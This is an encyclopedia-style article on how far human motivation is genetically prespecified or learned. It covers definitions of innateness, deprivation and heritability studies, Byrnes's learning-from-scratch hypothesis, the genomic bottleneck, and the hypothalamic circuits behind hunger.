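# How much of human motivation is genetically prespecified and how much is learned

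## What "innate" and "learned" mean for motivation

Human motivation consists of the wants and aversions that move people to act, from hunger and fear to ambition and a taste for old films. Some of it comes from the genome, the DNA a person inherits, and some comes from experience. Philosophers and psychologists have long disputed how much comes from each, and biologists, neuroscientists and artificial intelligence researchers now work on the question too.

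A want is innate, or prespecified, when it arises from genetically guided development and the person did not have to learn it from experience with the thing wanted. A learned value is a lasting preference or goal that a person acquires through experience. Almost no human want is wholly innate or wholly learned. Hunger seems to be the clearest example of an innate want, but what a hungry adult craves depends on the food they grew up eating. A love of chess takes years of playing to develop, but it also requires a brain that finds winning, company, or solving puzzles rewarding.

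Asking how much of a want is genetic is therefore problematic when the question is about one person. The philosopher Elliott Sober used height to show this, in an argument that appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics* (2009). No organism develops without an environment, so nobody can observe what the genes would have produced alone. Genes and food also don't each contribute a number of centimetres that add up to a person's height. The same holds for a fondness for coffee. Anastasi (1958), in *Heredity, Environment, and the Question "How?"*, noted that many psychologists regarded the controversy as dead, because nearly everyone accepted that heredity and environment both enter into all behaviour. She asked how they do so. For motivation, a workable version of her question is which part of a want the genome supplied and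 which part experience had to add.

Earlier psychologists named instincts without identifying which parts of the behaviour were innate. William James listed roughly forty human instincts in 1890, including one for cleanliness and one for concealing love affairs. Later lists ran from two instincts to 110. In 1919 the social psychologist Knight Dunlap criticised a writer who had posited a "pugnacious instinct" and inferred from it that war would always be necessary. Fighting may well have innate ingredients, but calling it an instinct doesn't identify them or give any reason to think the behaviour is fixed. James's own view was subtler than his list suggests, since he thought that most instincts serve to start a habit and fade once it has formed.

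### Four things a genome could supply

A genome could contribute to a want in at least four ways, which run from the most specific to the least:

1. A ready-made response is a link from a stimulus to a behaviour that works the first time the animal needs it. A newborn's sucking is an example.
2. A drive is an internal state, such as hunger, that makes some outcomes rewarding and others aversive. It acts through a reward signal, a signal in the brain that strengthens or weakens whatever thoughts and actions led to it. Here the genome fixes what feels good and leaves open how to get it.
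3. A guided learning rule determines what an animal learns from, when, and to what effect. In imprinting, a newly hatched chick or duckling becomes attached to a conspicuous object that it meets early, normally its mother, and follows her about. The rule is innate, but the chick has to learn what its mother looks like.
4. General learning machinery is equipment for learning with no particular goal in it: a wiring plan, rules for how connections between nerve cells change, and settings for how fast they change.

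An adult's attachment to a particular café might be traced back to a baby's liking for sweetness, though this is only an illustration and nobody has run the experiment. Soon after birth, sugar water on the tongue sets off licking and swallowing. This is a ready-made response, because the baby does it without being taught or knowing what sugar is. Hunger is a drive, and it makes the sweet taste more rewarding before a feed than after one. The reward signal strengthens whatever the child did just beforehand, so the child reaches for a bottle more often and, some years later, asks for cake more often, even though the genome specifies nothing about cake.

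A guided learning rule could operate next. Suppose the brain connects a flavour with how the body feels after a meal much more readily than it connects the colour of the curtains with that feeling. Coffee is bitter, but a person who drinks it with sugar and then feels alert could come to like the flavour for its own sake. General learning machinery accounts for the person's attachment to the street, the owner's face, and the corner table where a friend once shared good news. Eventually the person may drink the coffee unsweetened, arrive without any appetite, and still be upset when the café closes.

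No percentage describes the attachment to the café, but its innate and learned parts can be separated fairly clearly. The liking for sugar was prespecified, the link between flavour and bodily effect may have been, and the preference for this café over the one across the road was learned. Sugar may not be the only innate source of the attachment. An essay in Asterisk on the brain's built-in training signals lists warmth among the innate rewards and social bonding among the human instincts, and a café offers both.

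Innate and learned parts of a behaviour can be closely linked, as they are in birdsong. An essay in Asterisk describes how, in some species, a young bird memorises an older tutor's song and then practises it thousands of times. Certain nerve cells in its brain fire according to how closely each note matches the memory. According to the essay, the bird's urge to match the song is innate, even though the song itself is learned.

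The ranking from specific to general concerns only what the genome contributes, not how little the environment matters to a trait. The philosophers Paul Griffiths and Edouard Machery have argued that no single ranking of the second kind exists. In their example, the songs of other males have little influence on how a male brown-headed cowbird comes to sing, but a strong influence on how a song sparrow does. Courtship with females, however, shapes the cowbird's song far more than it shapes the songs of most sparrows, so which bird has the "more innate" song depends on which influence the researcher looks at.

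### The parts of the brain involved

The cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, handles most detailed perception, planning and language. It also holds most of what a person knows about a particular café. The striatum, a group of structures beneath the cortex, helps select actions according to how well they are likely to turn out. The amygdala, an almond-shaped cluster on each side of the brain, helps attach fear or appeal to things the animal has met before. The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, fine-tunes movement and contributes to other kinds of learning.

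The hypothalamus is a small region at the base of the brain that monitors and regulates the state of the body and is central to hunger, thirst, temperature, mating and aggression. The brainstem joins the brain to the spinal cord and controls breathing, swallowing and many reflexes. It also contains the superior colliculus, a visual centre that reacts quickly to motion, faces and threats. An animal can therefore respond to some sights before its cortex has finished processing them.

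Dopamine is a chemical messenger that carries one kind of reward signal. The firing of some of the cells that release it closely tracks reward-prediction error, the gap between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected. In its simplest form the error is δ = r − V, where r is the reward received and V is the reward expected. After each experience, the expectation moves a fraction α of the way towards the reward received, so V becomes V + αδ. If a first visit to the café has a reward of 1, the visitor expected 0, and α is 0.2, the expectation rises to 0.2. After a second equally good visit it is 0.36, and after ten it is about 0.89.

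The formula also helps separate the genome's possible contributions. A drive helps determine r, what counts as rewarding. The learning rate α is part of the general machinery. V, the value a person has come to place on this café, exists only because of the visits. Real brains have more than one such signal. Fruit flies, for example, have about twenty kinds of dopamine cell, which send output to different compartments of the fly's learning centre.

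Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, divides the brain into a "learning subsystem" and a "steering subsystem". The learning subsystem is mainly the cortex, striatum and cerebellum. He argues that it starts out with no useful output and learns all its skills during the animal's lifetime, though this is disputed. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is largely hardwired. It produces reflexes and the reward signals that train the learning subsystem.

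### Three questions that people run together

The word "innate" has itself caused much of the confusion. In 1991 the behavioural biologist Patrick Bateson counted at least six meanings: present at birth, different between individuals because of a genetic difference, adapted by evolution, unchanging throughout development, shared by the whole species, and not learned. He and the philosopher Matteo Mameli later collected 26 candidate definitions and found only eight free of obvious faults. Whether a human want is present at birth, whether all humans share it, and whether differences between people in that want are genetic are separate questions, and none of the answers settles whether the want is learned.

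A preference can be present at birth and still depend on earlier experience. Newly hatched mallard ducklings strongly prefer the call of a mallard mother to the calls of other species, even if their eggs were kept in isolation. The psychologist Gilbert Gottlieb noticed that ducklings begin to vocalise inside the egg and suspected that they were hearing themselves. *Developmental and dynamic systems* describes how the preference disappeared when he prevented them from vocalising, and how silenced ducklings that heard a chicken's call before hatching went on to prefer the chicken's. Traits can also appear long after birth without being learned, as the changes of puberty do more than a decade later.

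A trait that everyone shares may still be learned, because people have experiences in common as well as genes. The philosopher Stephen Stich gave the example of the belief that water quenches thirst. Practically everyone holds it, probably because practically everyone has been thirsty and drunk water.

Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait within a population that goes with genetic differences between individuals. *How Heritability Misleads about Race* (Block, 1996) shows how far this can differ from the everyday idea of a genetic trait. Genes cause human hands to have five fingers, but the heritability of finger number is very low because most of the variation comes from accidents and from disturbances before birth. When only women wore earrings, wearing them was highly heritable because it went with a chromosomal difference, even though no gene specifies earrings. The number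 and variety of a child's toys is also somewhat heritable, presumably because parents respond to what the child is like.

The finger example matters most for motivation because a drive that the genome builds into everyone in nearly the same form would leave few genetic differences to measure, so its heritability could be close to zero.

People easily confuse these questions, and scientific training may not prevent this. Griffiths and colleagues gave laypeople descriptions of birdsong that varied in whether the song resisted environmental influence, whether the whole species shared it, and whether it served a purpose. Each feature independently made readers more willing to call the song innate. Joshua Knobe and Richard Samuels later gave scientists a similar questionnaire and found much the same pattern, although their sample was fairly small.

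### The kinds of test and their limits

The classic method is deprivation rearing, in which an experimenter raises an animal without some experience and checks whether the behaviour appears anyway. If a songbird that has never heard its own species sings the normal song the following spring, it did not need to hear that song to produce it. Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen, founders of the biological study of animal behaviour, at first took such results to show that the behaviour was innate outright. The psychologist Daniel Lehrman objected in 1953 that they showed only that the missing experience was unnecessary, and Tinbergen came to agree. Gottlieb's ducklings support Lehrman's point, since a duckling isolated in its egg can still hear itself. Some influences are also hard to guess. For instance, how much a mother rat licks her male pups affects their sexual performance as adults.

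Deprivation can also damage the animal. *Origins of Knowledge* notes that rodents raised in the dark do not develop a normal visual cortex. If such an animal fails a later test, the cause might be this damage rather than a lack of learning. For ethical and practical reasons, researchers cannot fully control how primate babies, including humans, are raised. Much of the best evidence therefore comes from chicks and ducklings, which walk and feed themselves soon after hatching and do not need a parent present.

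Brain stimulation and lesion experiments can locate the cells behind a drive very precisely. If activating a group of cells makes a well-fed mouse eat, those cells can cause eating, and if destroying them stops a hungry mouse from eating, they are probably necessary for it. But most of these experiments use adult animals, whose circuits may owe some of their connections to experience. Judging whether the drive is innate therefore also requires evidence about how the circuit develops.

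Testing newborns comes closest to a deprivation experiment in humans. A response in the first hours of life cannot depend on months of upbringing, but it may depend on what the fetus heard or tasted in the womb. Newborns can also do so little that researchers must infer their preferences from sucking, facial expressions and gaze direction. A want that is missing at birth may be learned, or it may mature later.

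Selective breeding tests whether differences in a behaviour have a genetic component. The breeder picks parents that show an extreme form of the behaviour and measures their offspring. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heritability* gives heritability as h² = R/S, where S is how far the chosen parents exceed the population average and R is how far their offspring do. If the parents are 10 points tamer than average and the offspring 4 points tamer, heritability is 0.4. A large R proves that genes can shift the behaviour, but not whether they did so by weakening fear, strengthening a social reward or speeding up learning. Changed mothering may also account for some of the shift, unless pups from the different lines grow up with the same kind of mother.

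Researchers cannot selectively breed people, so they compare twins to answer a similar question. If identical twins resemble each other in some trait more than fraternal twins do, researchers attribute the extra resemblance to identical twins' greater genetic similarity. This assumes that both kinds of twins have equally similar surroundings. The method can be used to study complicated human attitudes, which experiments on chicks or mice cannot address. But it does not show how a trait develops in an individual, and it cannot detect drives that everyone has in common, however much of human behaviour they explain.

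### Why AI researchers take an interest

People who build learning machines face a similar division between what they specify in advance and what training adds. The essay in Asterisk names three ingredients of modern AI: architectures, learning rules and training signals. It argues that the field has largely mastered the first two but neglected the third, for which the brain offers the best-developed example. If the genome supplies mainly drives and learning rules, then ordinary human values develop from a fairly limited set of built-in signals, and AI designers might learn from how that happens. The same premise also raises the question of whether training an AI is more like a human lifetime than like evolution. Byrnes studies the brain because he expects advanced AI to end up with a similar two-part design. The essay concedes that if large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots,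 can reach general intelligence without such a design, his account of the brain is of little use to AI safety.

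## Whether the cortex starts with no useful content

If the cortex starts with no useful content, innate wants must be genetically specified elsewhere in the brain. Steven Byrnes takes this view. In the January 2026 revision of his account, he proposes that more than 90% of the human brain by volume learns from scratch, but that the hypothalamus and brainstem do not. The parts that learn from scratch include the cortex and striatum, which make up about 80% of the brain, and the cerebellum, which makes up roughly another 10%. Byrnes counts the hippocampus, which is important for memory and navigation, as part of the cortex. In his account, the
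signals these parts
send are effectively random at first and don't help the animal survive or reproduce until it learns.

He has narrowed the claim since an earlier version, which put the figure at 96%. In 2024 he excluded the thalamus, which relays signals to the cortex, and the pallidum, a deep structure that he thinks works partly as an extension of the brainstem. He also allows for minor exceptions and for learning before birth, since a fetus can hear sounds and feel its own movements.

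Byrnes accepts that the genome could give the cortex its learning rules, their speeds and a detailed plan of which areas connect to which, so he is not proposing a blank slate. He would even accept 50,000 different learning algorithms in 50,000 parts of the cortex. He rules out only connections that produce useful behaviour before any learning.

He also does not side with nurture against nature. He imagines a bird whose brainstem can already recognise a good song. The bird therefore needs no tutor, but it has to find out by trial and error how to sing the song. It would learn to sing from scratch, yet it would be reasonable to call the song itself innate.

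The hypothesis also isn't about plasticity in general, which covers any lasting change in the brain, including changes that aren't learning. A video game lowers a player's health score when a monster bites, but the game hasn't learned anything. The hypothalamus and brainstem also undergo changes of this kind. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) lists puberty, body fat and social dominance as triggers that change the relative strength of an animal's drives.

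### Uniform tissue and random wiring

One of Byrnes's arguments starts from his view that every part of the cortex runs more or less the same algorithm, even though an adult's cortex handles vision, hearing, movement, language and planning. If so, its areas must differ mainly in the input they receive and what they have learned from it, much as engineers can train one type of artificial network to produce text, images or music.

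The cortex isn't uniform. Some areas have three layers of cells and others six or more, and the layers vary in thickness and in the shapes of their cells. Byrnes regards these differences as different settings of one algorithm, partly because the three-layered and six-layered types shade into each other. Even if he is right, the cortex could still start with useful content, and that content could differ between areas. Byrnes says he can't see how the brain would do this, but whether it could depends on how finely the genome can control individual connections.

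Byrnes's argument from random wiring addresses that point. In several parts of the brain, a modest number of incoming fibres spreads out over a very large number of tiny cells, each of which combines a few of the inputs. Neuroscientists call this pattern separation, because it makes the responses to similar inputs more distinct. Byrnes thinks the mixing is random at the smallest scale. Suppose each cell connects to 4 of 20 nearby fibres. There are 4,845 possible combinations, and the genome doesn't determine which cell gets which. It therefore can't set the next layer of connections to make use of a particular cell, and the animal has to learn which cells are informative.

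The argument is strongest for the cerebellum and the fruit fly's learning centre, where this arrangement is well known. It is more doubtful for the cortex, because the motor cortex largely lacks the layer of small cells that would do the mixing, and Byrnes infers the randomness from indirect evidence.

Chen and Macosko add evidence from counts of cell types. In 2023 several groups published atlases of the whole mouse brain, for which they measured gene activity in very large numbers of single cells and sorted the cells into types. They found the greatest variety in the brainstem, hypothalamus, thalamus and pallidum. Many neuroscientists had expected the cortex to be the most varied region, with one estimate as high as 1,000 types. The cortex, hippocampus, striatum and cerebellum have far more neurons but consist largely of a few types repeated many times, with modest local variation.

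Chen and Macosko relate the number of neurons N in a region to the number of types T with a power law, T = cN^k, where c is a constant. They propose that k is below 1 in the learning regions and above 1 in the steering regions. To use invented values, a region with 100 times as many neurons would have only 10 times as many types if k were 0.5, but about 250 times as many if k were 1.2. Growth with k above 1 can't continue indefinitely, because a region can't have more types than cells.

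Their explanation is that a learning system gains capacity from extra copies of the same parts, whereas each innate behaviour needs its own parts. Swallowing, for example, requires the brainstem to activate dozens of muscles in sequence while checking the animal's breathing and the contents of its mouth and stomach. The genome has to provide for all of this, because an animal that learned to swallow by trial and error might choke.

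Chen and Macosko's paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. They thank Byrnes for the idea of the two subsystems and for help with the writing, so their interpretation of the atlas data is not independent of him, although the data are. The counts are good evidence that the brain's specialised parts evolved mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, but weaker evidence about the state in which the repeated parts begin. An artificial network of identical units can hold a great deal of knowledge in its connections, so having few cell types doesn't prove a lack of content. Chen and Macosko also place compassion, social bonding and curiosity among the innate drives of the steering subsystem, which cell counts cannot confirm.

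### Ferrets that see with their auditory cortex

Researchers can test more directly whether auditory cortex starts with auditory content by sending it signals from the eye, as Mriganka Sur and his colleagues did in newborn ferrets. *Cortical GABAergic Interneurons in Cross-Modal Plasticity following Early Blindness* describes the procedure. The surgeon damages the superior colliculus, where many fibres from the eye normally end, and cuts the fibres that carry sound signals to the auditory part of the thalamus. Fibres from the eye then grow into the vacated auditory thalamus, which passes their signals on to auditory cortex.

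Auditory cortex normally contains a map of sound frequency, which reflects the layout of the inner ear. In *A map of visual space induced in primary auditory cortex*, Roe, Pallas and colleagues found that the rewired cortex contained a map of the retina instead. Cells in visual cortex also tend to respond best to edges at a particular angle, which is called orientation selectivity. In *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000) compared four rewired ferrets with three normal ones and found that cells in the rewired auditory cortex were as sharply tuned to orientation as cells in normal visual cortex.

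The rewired cortex still differed from normal visual cortex. In visual cortex, cells that prefer similar angles cluster together, and the preferred angle rotates around points called pinwheel centres. Sharma and colleagues counted 4.5 of these centres per square millimetre in normal visual cortex but only 1.1 in the rewired cortex, where the clusters were also larger and less regular. The sideways connections within the rewired area had some features of visual cortex and some of auditory cortex. *Cross-modal reorganization of callosal connectivity without altering thalamocortical projections* (Pallas, Littman and Moore, 1999) reports that rewiring changed the connections between the two hemispheres but not those from thalamus to cortex. The new input evidently changed the cortex considerably but left some of its original organisation in place.

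In 2000 Sur's laboratory also tested how the ferrets experienced these signals. The researchers rewired only one side of each ferret's brain, leaving a normal visual pathway on the other. According to Mind Hacks' *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006), the ferrets learned to go one way for a light shown to the normal side and the other way for a sound. The researchers then showed a light to the rewired side. If the ferrets had experienced it as a sound, they should have gone the way they had learned for sounds, but they went the way they had learned for lights. They could also tell coarse stripes from fine ones through the rewired pathway, although less sharply than with normal vision.

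*Against cortical reorganisation* (Makin and Krakauer, 2023) describes a further check. After the researchers destroyed the normal visual part of the thalamus, the ferrets could still detect lights. When the researchers destroyed the rewired auditory cortex as well, the ferrets' detection of lights collapsed but they could still detect sounds, so they had been using the rewired cortex to detect the lights.

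Makin and Krakauer nevertheless deny that auditory cortex had acquired a new function. They count an area as reorganised only if it receives a new input, performs a new computation and uses that computation in behaviour. They accept that the rewired cortex had a new input and new responses to it. But the ferrets only had to notice a light, which doesn't require orientation selectivity, and auditory cortex may already have been able to detect a signal of any kind. They argue more generally that inherited structure limits which functions an area of cortex can take on at any age.

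The ferret experiment is strong evidence against an auditory cortex with fixed auditory content. Byrnes could agree with Makin and Krakauer that different areas of cortex perform similar operations, but he would still disagree with them about whether those operations are useful before any learning. The experiment can't settle this, because the researchers tested grown ferrets whose auditory cortex had been receiving visual signals since infancy.

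### Monkeys raised without faces

Face recognition is a good test because faces matter socially to primates from birth and the adult cortex has areas that respond much more strongly to faces than to anything else. In 2017 Michael Arcaro and colleagues published an experiment in which they raised macaques without letting them see a face. According to *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology*, for a year the caretakers wore masks, and dividers hid the other monkeys in the room but let their sounds and smells through. The young monkeys could still see human hands and bodies.

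Brain scans then showed no face areas. The monkeys did have areas for hands, bodies and scenes, in the usual places, so the deprivation had not damaged their visual cortex in general. Even after they began to see faces, their face-selective areas never became as strong as those of normally raised monkeys. The researchers suggest that the monkeys may have missed a sensitive period or may have learned to look at the world differently.

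Normally raised monkeys also seem to lack face areas at birth. *Development of the macaque face-patch system* followed four infant macaques that lived with their mothers, and scanned two of them intensively from 10 days old to more than two years old.

The evidence on whether monkeys prefer to look at faces is less consistent. *Face processing in animal models* reviews experiments in which Japanese macaques that had seen no faces for several months still preferred faces, both monkey and human, once allowed to see them. They later came to prefer whichever kind they saw most. Arcaro's monkeys did not look preferentially at faces. The species and methods differed, so the conflict might have several causes. If the preference is innate, it could arise in the brainstem, which controls much of a newborn's behaviour, and lead the infant to look at faces, from which its cortex then learns.

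Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, removed every image that contained a face from the training set of AlexNet, an artificial neural network that classifies pictures. The trained network still sorted and distinguished faces without significant impairment, and some of its units became face-selective, although less so than usual. General experience of objects can evidently supply part of what recognising faces requires. Finding a face-selective area in an animal that had never seen a face therefore wouldn't by itself prove that the genome contained a description of faces.

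### Growing up without a cortex

Basic drives do not seem to depend on content in the cortex. Rats whose cortex is surgically removed shortly after birth still grow up to eat, drink, groom and play, and the males can mate, although they are all clumsier than other rats and handle food less skilfully.

In 2007, the neuroscientist Björn Merker described children with hydranencephaly, a comparable human condition in which fluid replaces most of the cerebral hemispheres before birth. He observed that they smile and laugh, fuss or arch their backs when something displeases them, and respond differently to familiar people and strangers. Some have a favourite toy or tune. These children are severely disabled, but they clearly like some things and dislike others.

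Both findings suggest that the brain can produce many wants without a cortex. They don't prove that a normal cortex contains no innate wants, because it might duplicate those produced beneath it, and a brain that develops without a cortex may compensate for the loss. No child is born knowing a particular tune, so the children who have a favourite one learned to like it with very little cortex. Many children with the condition keep small remnants of cortex, which might contribute to this learning. Byrnes's hypothesis is also compatible with it, since he includes the striatum and cerebellum in the learning subsystem and the condition usually spares the cerebellum.

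### Order that appears before experience

Critics of learning from scratch often point to structure in the cortex that develops before an animal has seen anything. For example, cells in visual cortex are selective for orientation even in animals whose eyelids researchers have kept closed since birth. This refutes the crude idea that the cortex stays disordered until the eyes open.

It doesn't refute Byrnes, because the retina is active before an animal can see. Waves of activity sweep across it, so neighbouring cells fire at nearly the same time, much as they will later when an edge moves across the view. Blocking these waves severely disrupts the visual cortex. Mutant mice with less coordinated waves have abnormal responses in visual cortex and fail to follow moving stripes. Byrnes suggests that the waves may serve as practice data for a learning algorithm.

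If he is right, orientation selectivity is both learned from scratch and prespecified. The cortex learns it from activity that the animal's own development generates, without the animal having seen a real edge. A genome could provide other content in the same way, including content relevant to wants. This also makes the hypothesis harder to test, since almost any order in a newborn's cortex might have been learned before birth.

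Retinal waves can't account for everything. Sharma and colleagues note that ocular dominance columns, strips of visual cortex that respond mainly to one eye, can develop even when input from the retina is absent from an early stage. Whether sorting signals by eye is useful content or merely part of the wiring plan depends partly on how "useful content" is defined. A developing brain grows and adjusts at the same time, with no obvious point at which construction ends and learning begins.

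Genes also divide the cortex into areas. Makin and Krakauer argue that each area gets its identity from gene expression, which electrical activity then modifies. They also argue that the map of the body in sensory and motor cortex is largely settled by birth. This contradicts the idea that the cortex is a blank slate, but Byrnes can accept it because he allows the genome to specify which inputs reach each area and how the area learns from them.

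In 2025 Tal Sharf's group at the University of California, Santa Cruz, reported that neurons in human brain organoids fired in recurring sequences, although the tissue had never received sensory input. Organoids are small pieces of brain-like tissue grown from stem cells. Byrnes describes early cortical signals as random, which is too strong if he means that they have no pattern. His main claim, however, is that the signals are not yet useful to the animal, and organoids cannot test this because they have no body or behaviour. The sequences might be a framework that makes later learning quicker.

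The hippocampus is a harder case. In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador points out that a map of space appears there the first time rat pups explore an open area outside the nest. The map consists of place cells, each of which fires when the animal is in a particular spot. Zador concludes that the tendency to form such maps is innate and that their content is learned, since the cells form a new map in each new environment. This is compatible with Byrnes's view if the pups learn the map very quickly or have already practised in the nest. An area of cortex would contradict that view more clearly if it guided an animal correctly on the first occasion, even though researchers had prevented any patterned activity from reaching it during development.

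### How much a genome can hold

Zador argues that the genome encodes most animal behaviour and that learning plays a smaller part than AI researchers tend to assume. He begins with the amount of data artificial networks need. One system learned to answer questions about pictures from more than ten million labelled examples. A child would have to ask a question every second, day and night, for nearly four months to get as many. Many AI researchers infer that children must have a powerful way of learning without labels.

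Zador doubts this could be enough, because many animals have almost no time to learn. A colt can walk within hours, and spiders hatch ready to hunt. Rats avoid the smell of fox urine, and mice respond defensively to a shape looming overhead. Natural selection should also favour early competence. If one species performs at 98% of its adult level at birth and another at 50%, the first will lose fewer young and breed sooner, other things being equal. Learning is worth the delay when the environment changes too fast for evolution to follow. For instance, a fruit-eating animal might have an innate tendency to look for trees but has to learn where the local fruit grows.

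His most striking example is burrowing in deer mice. Closely related species dig burrows that differ greatly in length and complexity. Pups raised by a foster mother of another species still dig the burrows of their biological parents, so they can't be learning the design from the mother who raises them. The genome might specify the digging movements themselves, or it might make a certain kind of tunnel satisfying, and the mouse would then learn how to dig one, like Byrnes's imaginary bird.

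Much of this is compatible with learning from scratch. The response to a looming shape, for example, runs through the brainstem, where Byrnes expects innate behaviour to be. But Zador also extends his argument to the cortex. He thinks innate circuits there may provide a scaffold for recognising faces and learning language, to which experience adds the particular faces and words. Byrnes could accept a scaffold of wiring and learning rules, but would have to reject one that already recognised a face.

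The size of the genome limits what such a scaffold could contain. The human genome has about 3 × 10⁹ letters, each one of four and so carrying 2 bits, for a total of 6 × 10⁹ bits, or 750 megabytes, which Zador rounds up to a gigabyte. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with at least 10³ connections each, so at least 10¹⁴ connections. Specifying which of the 10¹¹ neurons a connection targets takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits. A complete list would therefore need about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, some 600,000 times what the genome could hold even if it encoded nothing else. Zador puts the gap at six orders of magnitude, or a factor of a million.

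The genome of the roundworm *C. elegans* is large enough to specify every connection between its neurons. The worm has 302 neurons, so a table of every possible connection would have about 90,000 entries. At one bit per entry, the genome could hold about 2,000 such tables. Genetically similar worms do have much the same wiring.

The human genome is too small to list the brain's connections one by one, a limit Zador calls the genomic bottleneck. The genome therefore has to specify rules for wiring, just as a single rule that every cell connects to its four nearest neighbours can produce a grid of any size. The cortex could still start with useful content, because some useful networks might have a short description. The genome's 750 megabytes could also hold a long list of drives, even if most of that space is needed for other things.

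### Simulating innate ability

In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) tested how much ability can pass through such a bottleneck. They used one artificial network, which performed a task, to represent the brain, and a much smaller one to represent the genome. Each neuron in the brain network had a label made of binary digits, which represented the molecules on a real neuron's surface. The genome network took the labels of two neurons and gave the strength of the connection between them.

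The researchers first trained the brain network briefly on its task. They then trained the genome network to approximate the resulting connection strengths, built a new brain network from its output, and repeated the cycle. At the end, they measured how well a newly built brain network performed before any training of its own.

For recognising handwritten digits, the brain network had about 600,000 connections and the genome network about 2,000 parameters, a 322-fold compression. Before any training, the brain network identified 94% of new digits correctly, compared with about 10% for a random network and about 98% for a fully trained one. With 1,038-fold compression, the untrained network still reached 79%. When the researchers shuffled the connection strengths, performance fell to chance, so the ability depended on how the strengths were arranged, not just on their typical size.

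They repeated the experiment with colour photographs of things such as cats and aeroplanes. A network with 92-fold compression scored 76% before training, against 89% for a fully trained one. The inherited connections gave it a head start, but it then learned no faster than a random network would have from the same level.

The results were mixed when the task was new. A network that started with connections for recognising digits learned to recognise clothing slightly more slowly than one that started with random connections, as if it first had to unlearn the digits. Connections for recognising photographs helped with house numbers, especially in the early layers, which detect simple features. Those in the last two layers slowed learning because they were too specific to the original pictures.

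The method also worked for behaviour. In a video game about shooting down enemy ships, a network with 492-fold compression started out playing almost as well as a fully trained one. In another task, a simulated cheetah had to run as fast as possible. Ordinary training often produced cheetahs that tumbled along on their heads or slid on their backs, which still earned plenty of reward. Cheetahs that began with compressed connections ran in the conventional way, apparently because compression favoured simple solutions over peculiar ones.

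The experiment shows that a small genome doesn't mean the brain starts empty, since a short description can produce a network that works at once. It doesn't show that brains develop this way. The compression ranged from about 5-fold for the cheetah to about 4,000-fold for the video game, while a human genome would need about 600,000-fold. Shuvaev and colleagues argue that the genome network needs to grow only slowly as the brain network gets larger, but they haven't demonstrated this at anything like the scale of a cortex. Their simulated genome also copied what the previous generation had learned, which real genomes can't do, as the researchers acknowledge.

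Midler and Vazquez (2026), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, removed that shortcut. In each generation, they had a population of networks practise a task, then selected those that performed best. The offspring inherited their parents' starting connections, with small random changes, but not the changes made by practice. Selection could therefore favour an ability to learn without directly passing on anything learned.

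The networks first had to balance a pole on a moving cart. Before practice, networks evolved for 2,000 generations did no better than random ones, keeping the pole up for about 5 time steps, compared with about 7 for an untrained network. Networks trained in the usual ways reached the maximum of 1,000. But the evolved networks' movements matched those of successful networks more often than chance would predict.

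The second task was to learn facts about living things, such as that a canary can fly. Evolution again did not improve the networks' performance before training, but it made them learn roughly ten times faster. A network without any evolution needed an average of 1,597 rounds of training to reach the target, while one evolved for 4,000 generations needed 148.

The tasks are small, and the networks evolved on the same facts they later had to learn, so the result is weak evidence about learning in general. The simulation also has no bottleneck, because the offspring inherit every connection. The journal eLife published the work as a reviewed preprint in August 2026, rating the evidence incomplete and questioning how far the models differ from earlier ones.

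The two simulations show that a good start and fast learning do not always go together. Shuvaev and colleagues' networks began with useful content, but it did not help them learn faster on the photographs. Midler and Vazquez's networks learned quickly despite starting with no useful output, which fits Byrnes's description of the cortex as useless at first but far from a blank slate.

Whether a real cortex starts with useful content depends partly on how precisely its cells can recognise one another. Shuvaev and colleagues gave every neuron its own label; ten binary digits are enough to distinguish 1,024 neurons. In the mouse atlases, the cortex consists of a few cell types in enormous numbers. If neighbouring cells of the same type carry the same molecular labels, the genome cannot specify different connections for each, and local wiring would have to be random, as Byrnes supposes. But biologists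 define cell types by broad patterns of gene activity, and cells of one type may still differ in finer ways. For example, the amount of a marker they carry may vary with their position in the tissue. Such gradients could let the genome give the cortex some useful content, though probably not by specifying individual connections.

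## Hunger and salt appetite

Hunger is one of the best-studied drives that the genome seems to specify outside the cortex. Researchers have traced it from hormones in the blood to a small group of cells in the hypothalamus, and from there to the dopamine system. Salt appetite allows a cleaner experiment because laboratory rats have almost never been short of salt, so an experimenter can observe what they do the first time they are.

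### The cells behind hunger

Fat cells release the hormone leptin, so blood leptin levels fall as an animal gets thinner. An empty stomach releases another hormone, ghrelin. Leptin quiets and ghrelin excites AgRP neurons, which lie in the arcuate nucleus at the base of the hypothalamus and are named after the agouti-related protein they release. According to *Hunger and Satiety Gauge Reward Sensitivity*, these neurons also respond to low blood sugar and to taste. An animal that has not eaten for a day therefore has very active AgRP neurons.

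AgRP neurons work by inhibiting other cells. POMC neurons, which are mixed in among the AgRP neurons, have the opposite effect on appetite. They release a hormone that activates the melanocortin-4 receptor (MC4R) on cells elsewhere in the brain, which reduces eating. AgRP neurons release AgRP, which blocks the same receptor, and two other inhibitory substances, neuropeptide Y (NPY) and GABA.

Aponte, Atasoy and Sternson (2010) gave the AgRP neurons of mice a light-sensitive protein, so that shining light into the brain made the neurons fire (*AGRP neurons are sufficient to orchestrate feeding behavior rapidly and without training*). Well-fed mice began to eat voraciously within minutes, and ate nearly as much as mice that had gone without food for 24 hours. Activating 800 cells was enough to make them eat. They ate more when the researchers activated more cells or made the cells fire faster,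 and they chose to eat rather than drink. The mice had never experienced the stimulation before, so they can't have learned to eat in response to it.

However, the mice were adults and had eaten solid food for weeks. The experiment shows that a mouse doesn't have to learn how to respond when its AgRP neurons fire, but it doesn't show that a mouse with no experience of food would know what to eat.

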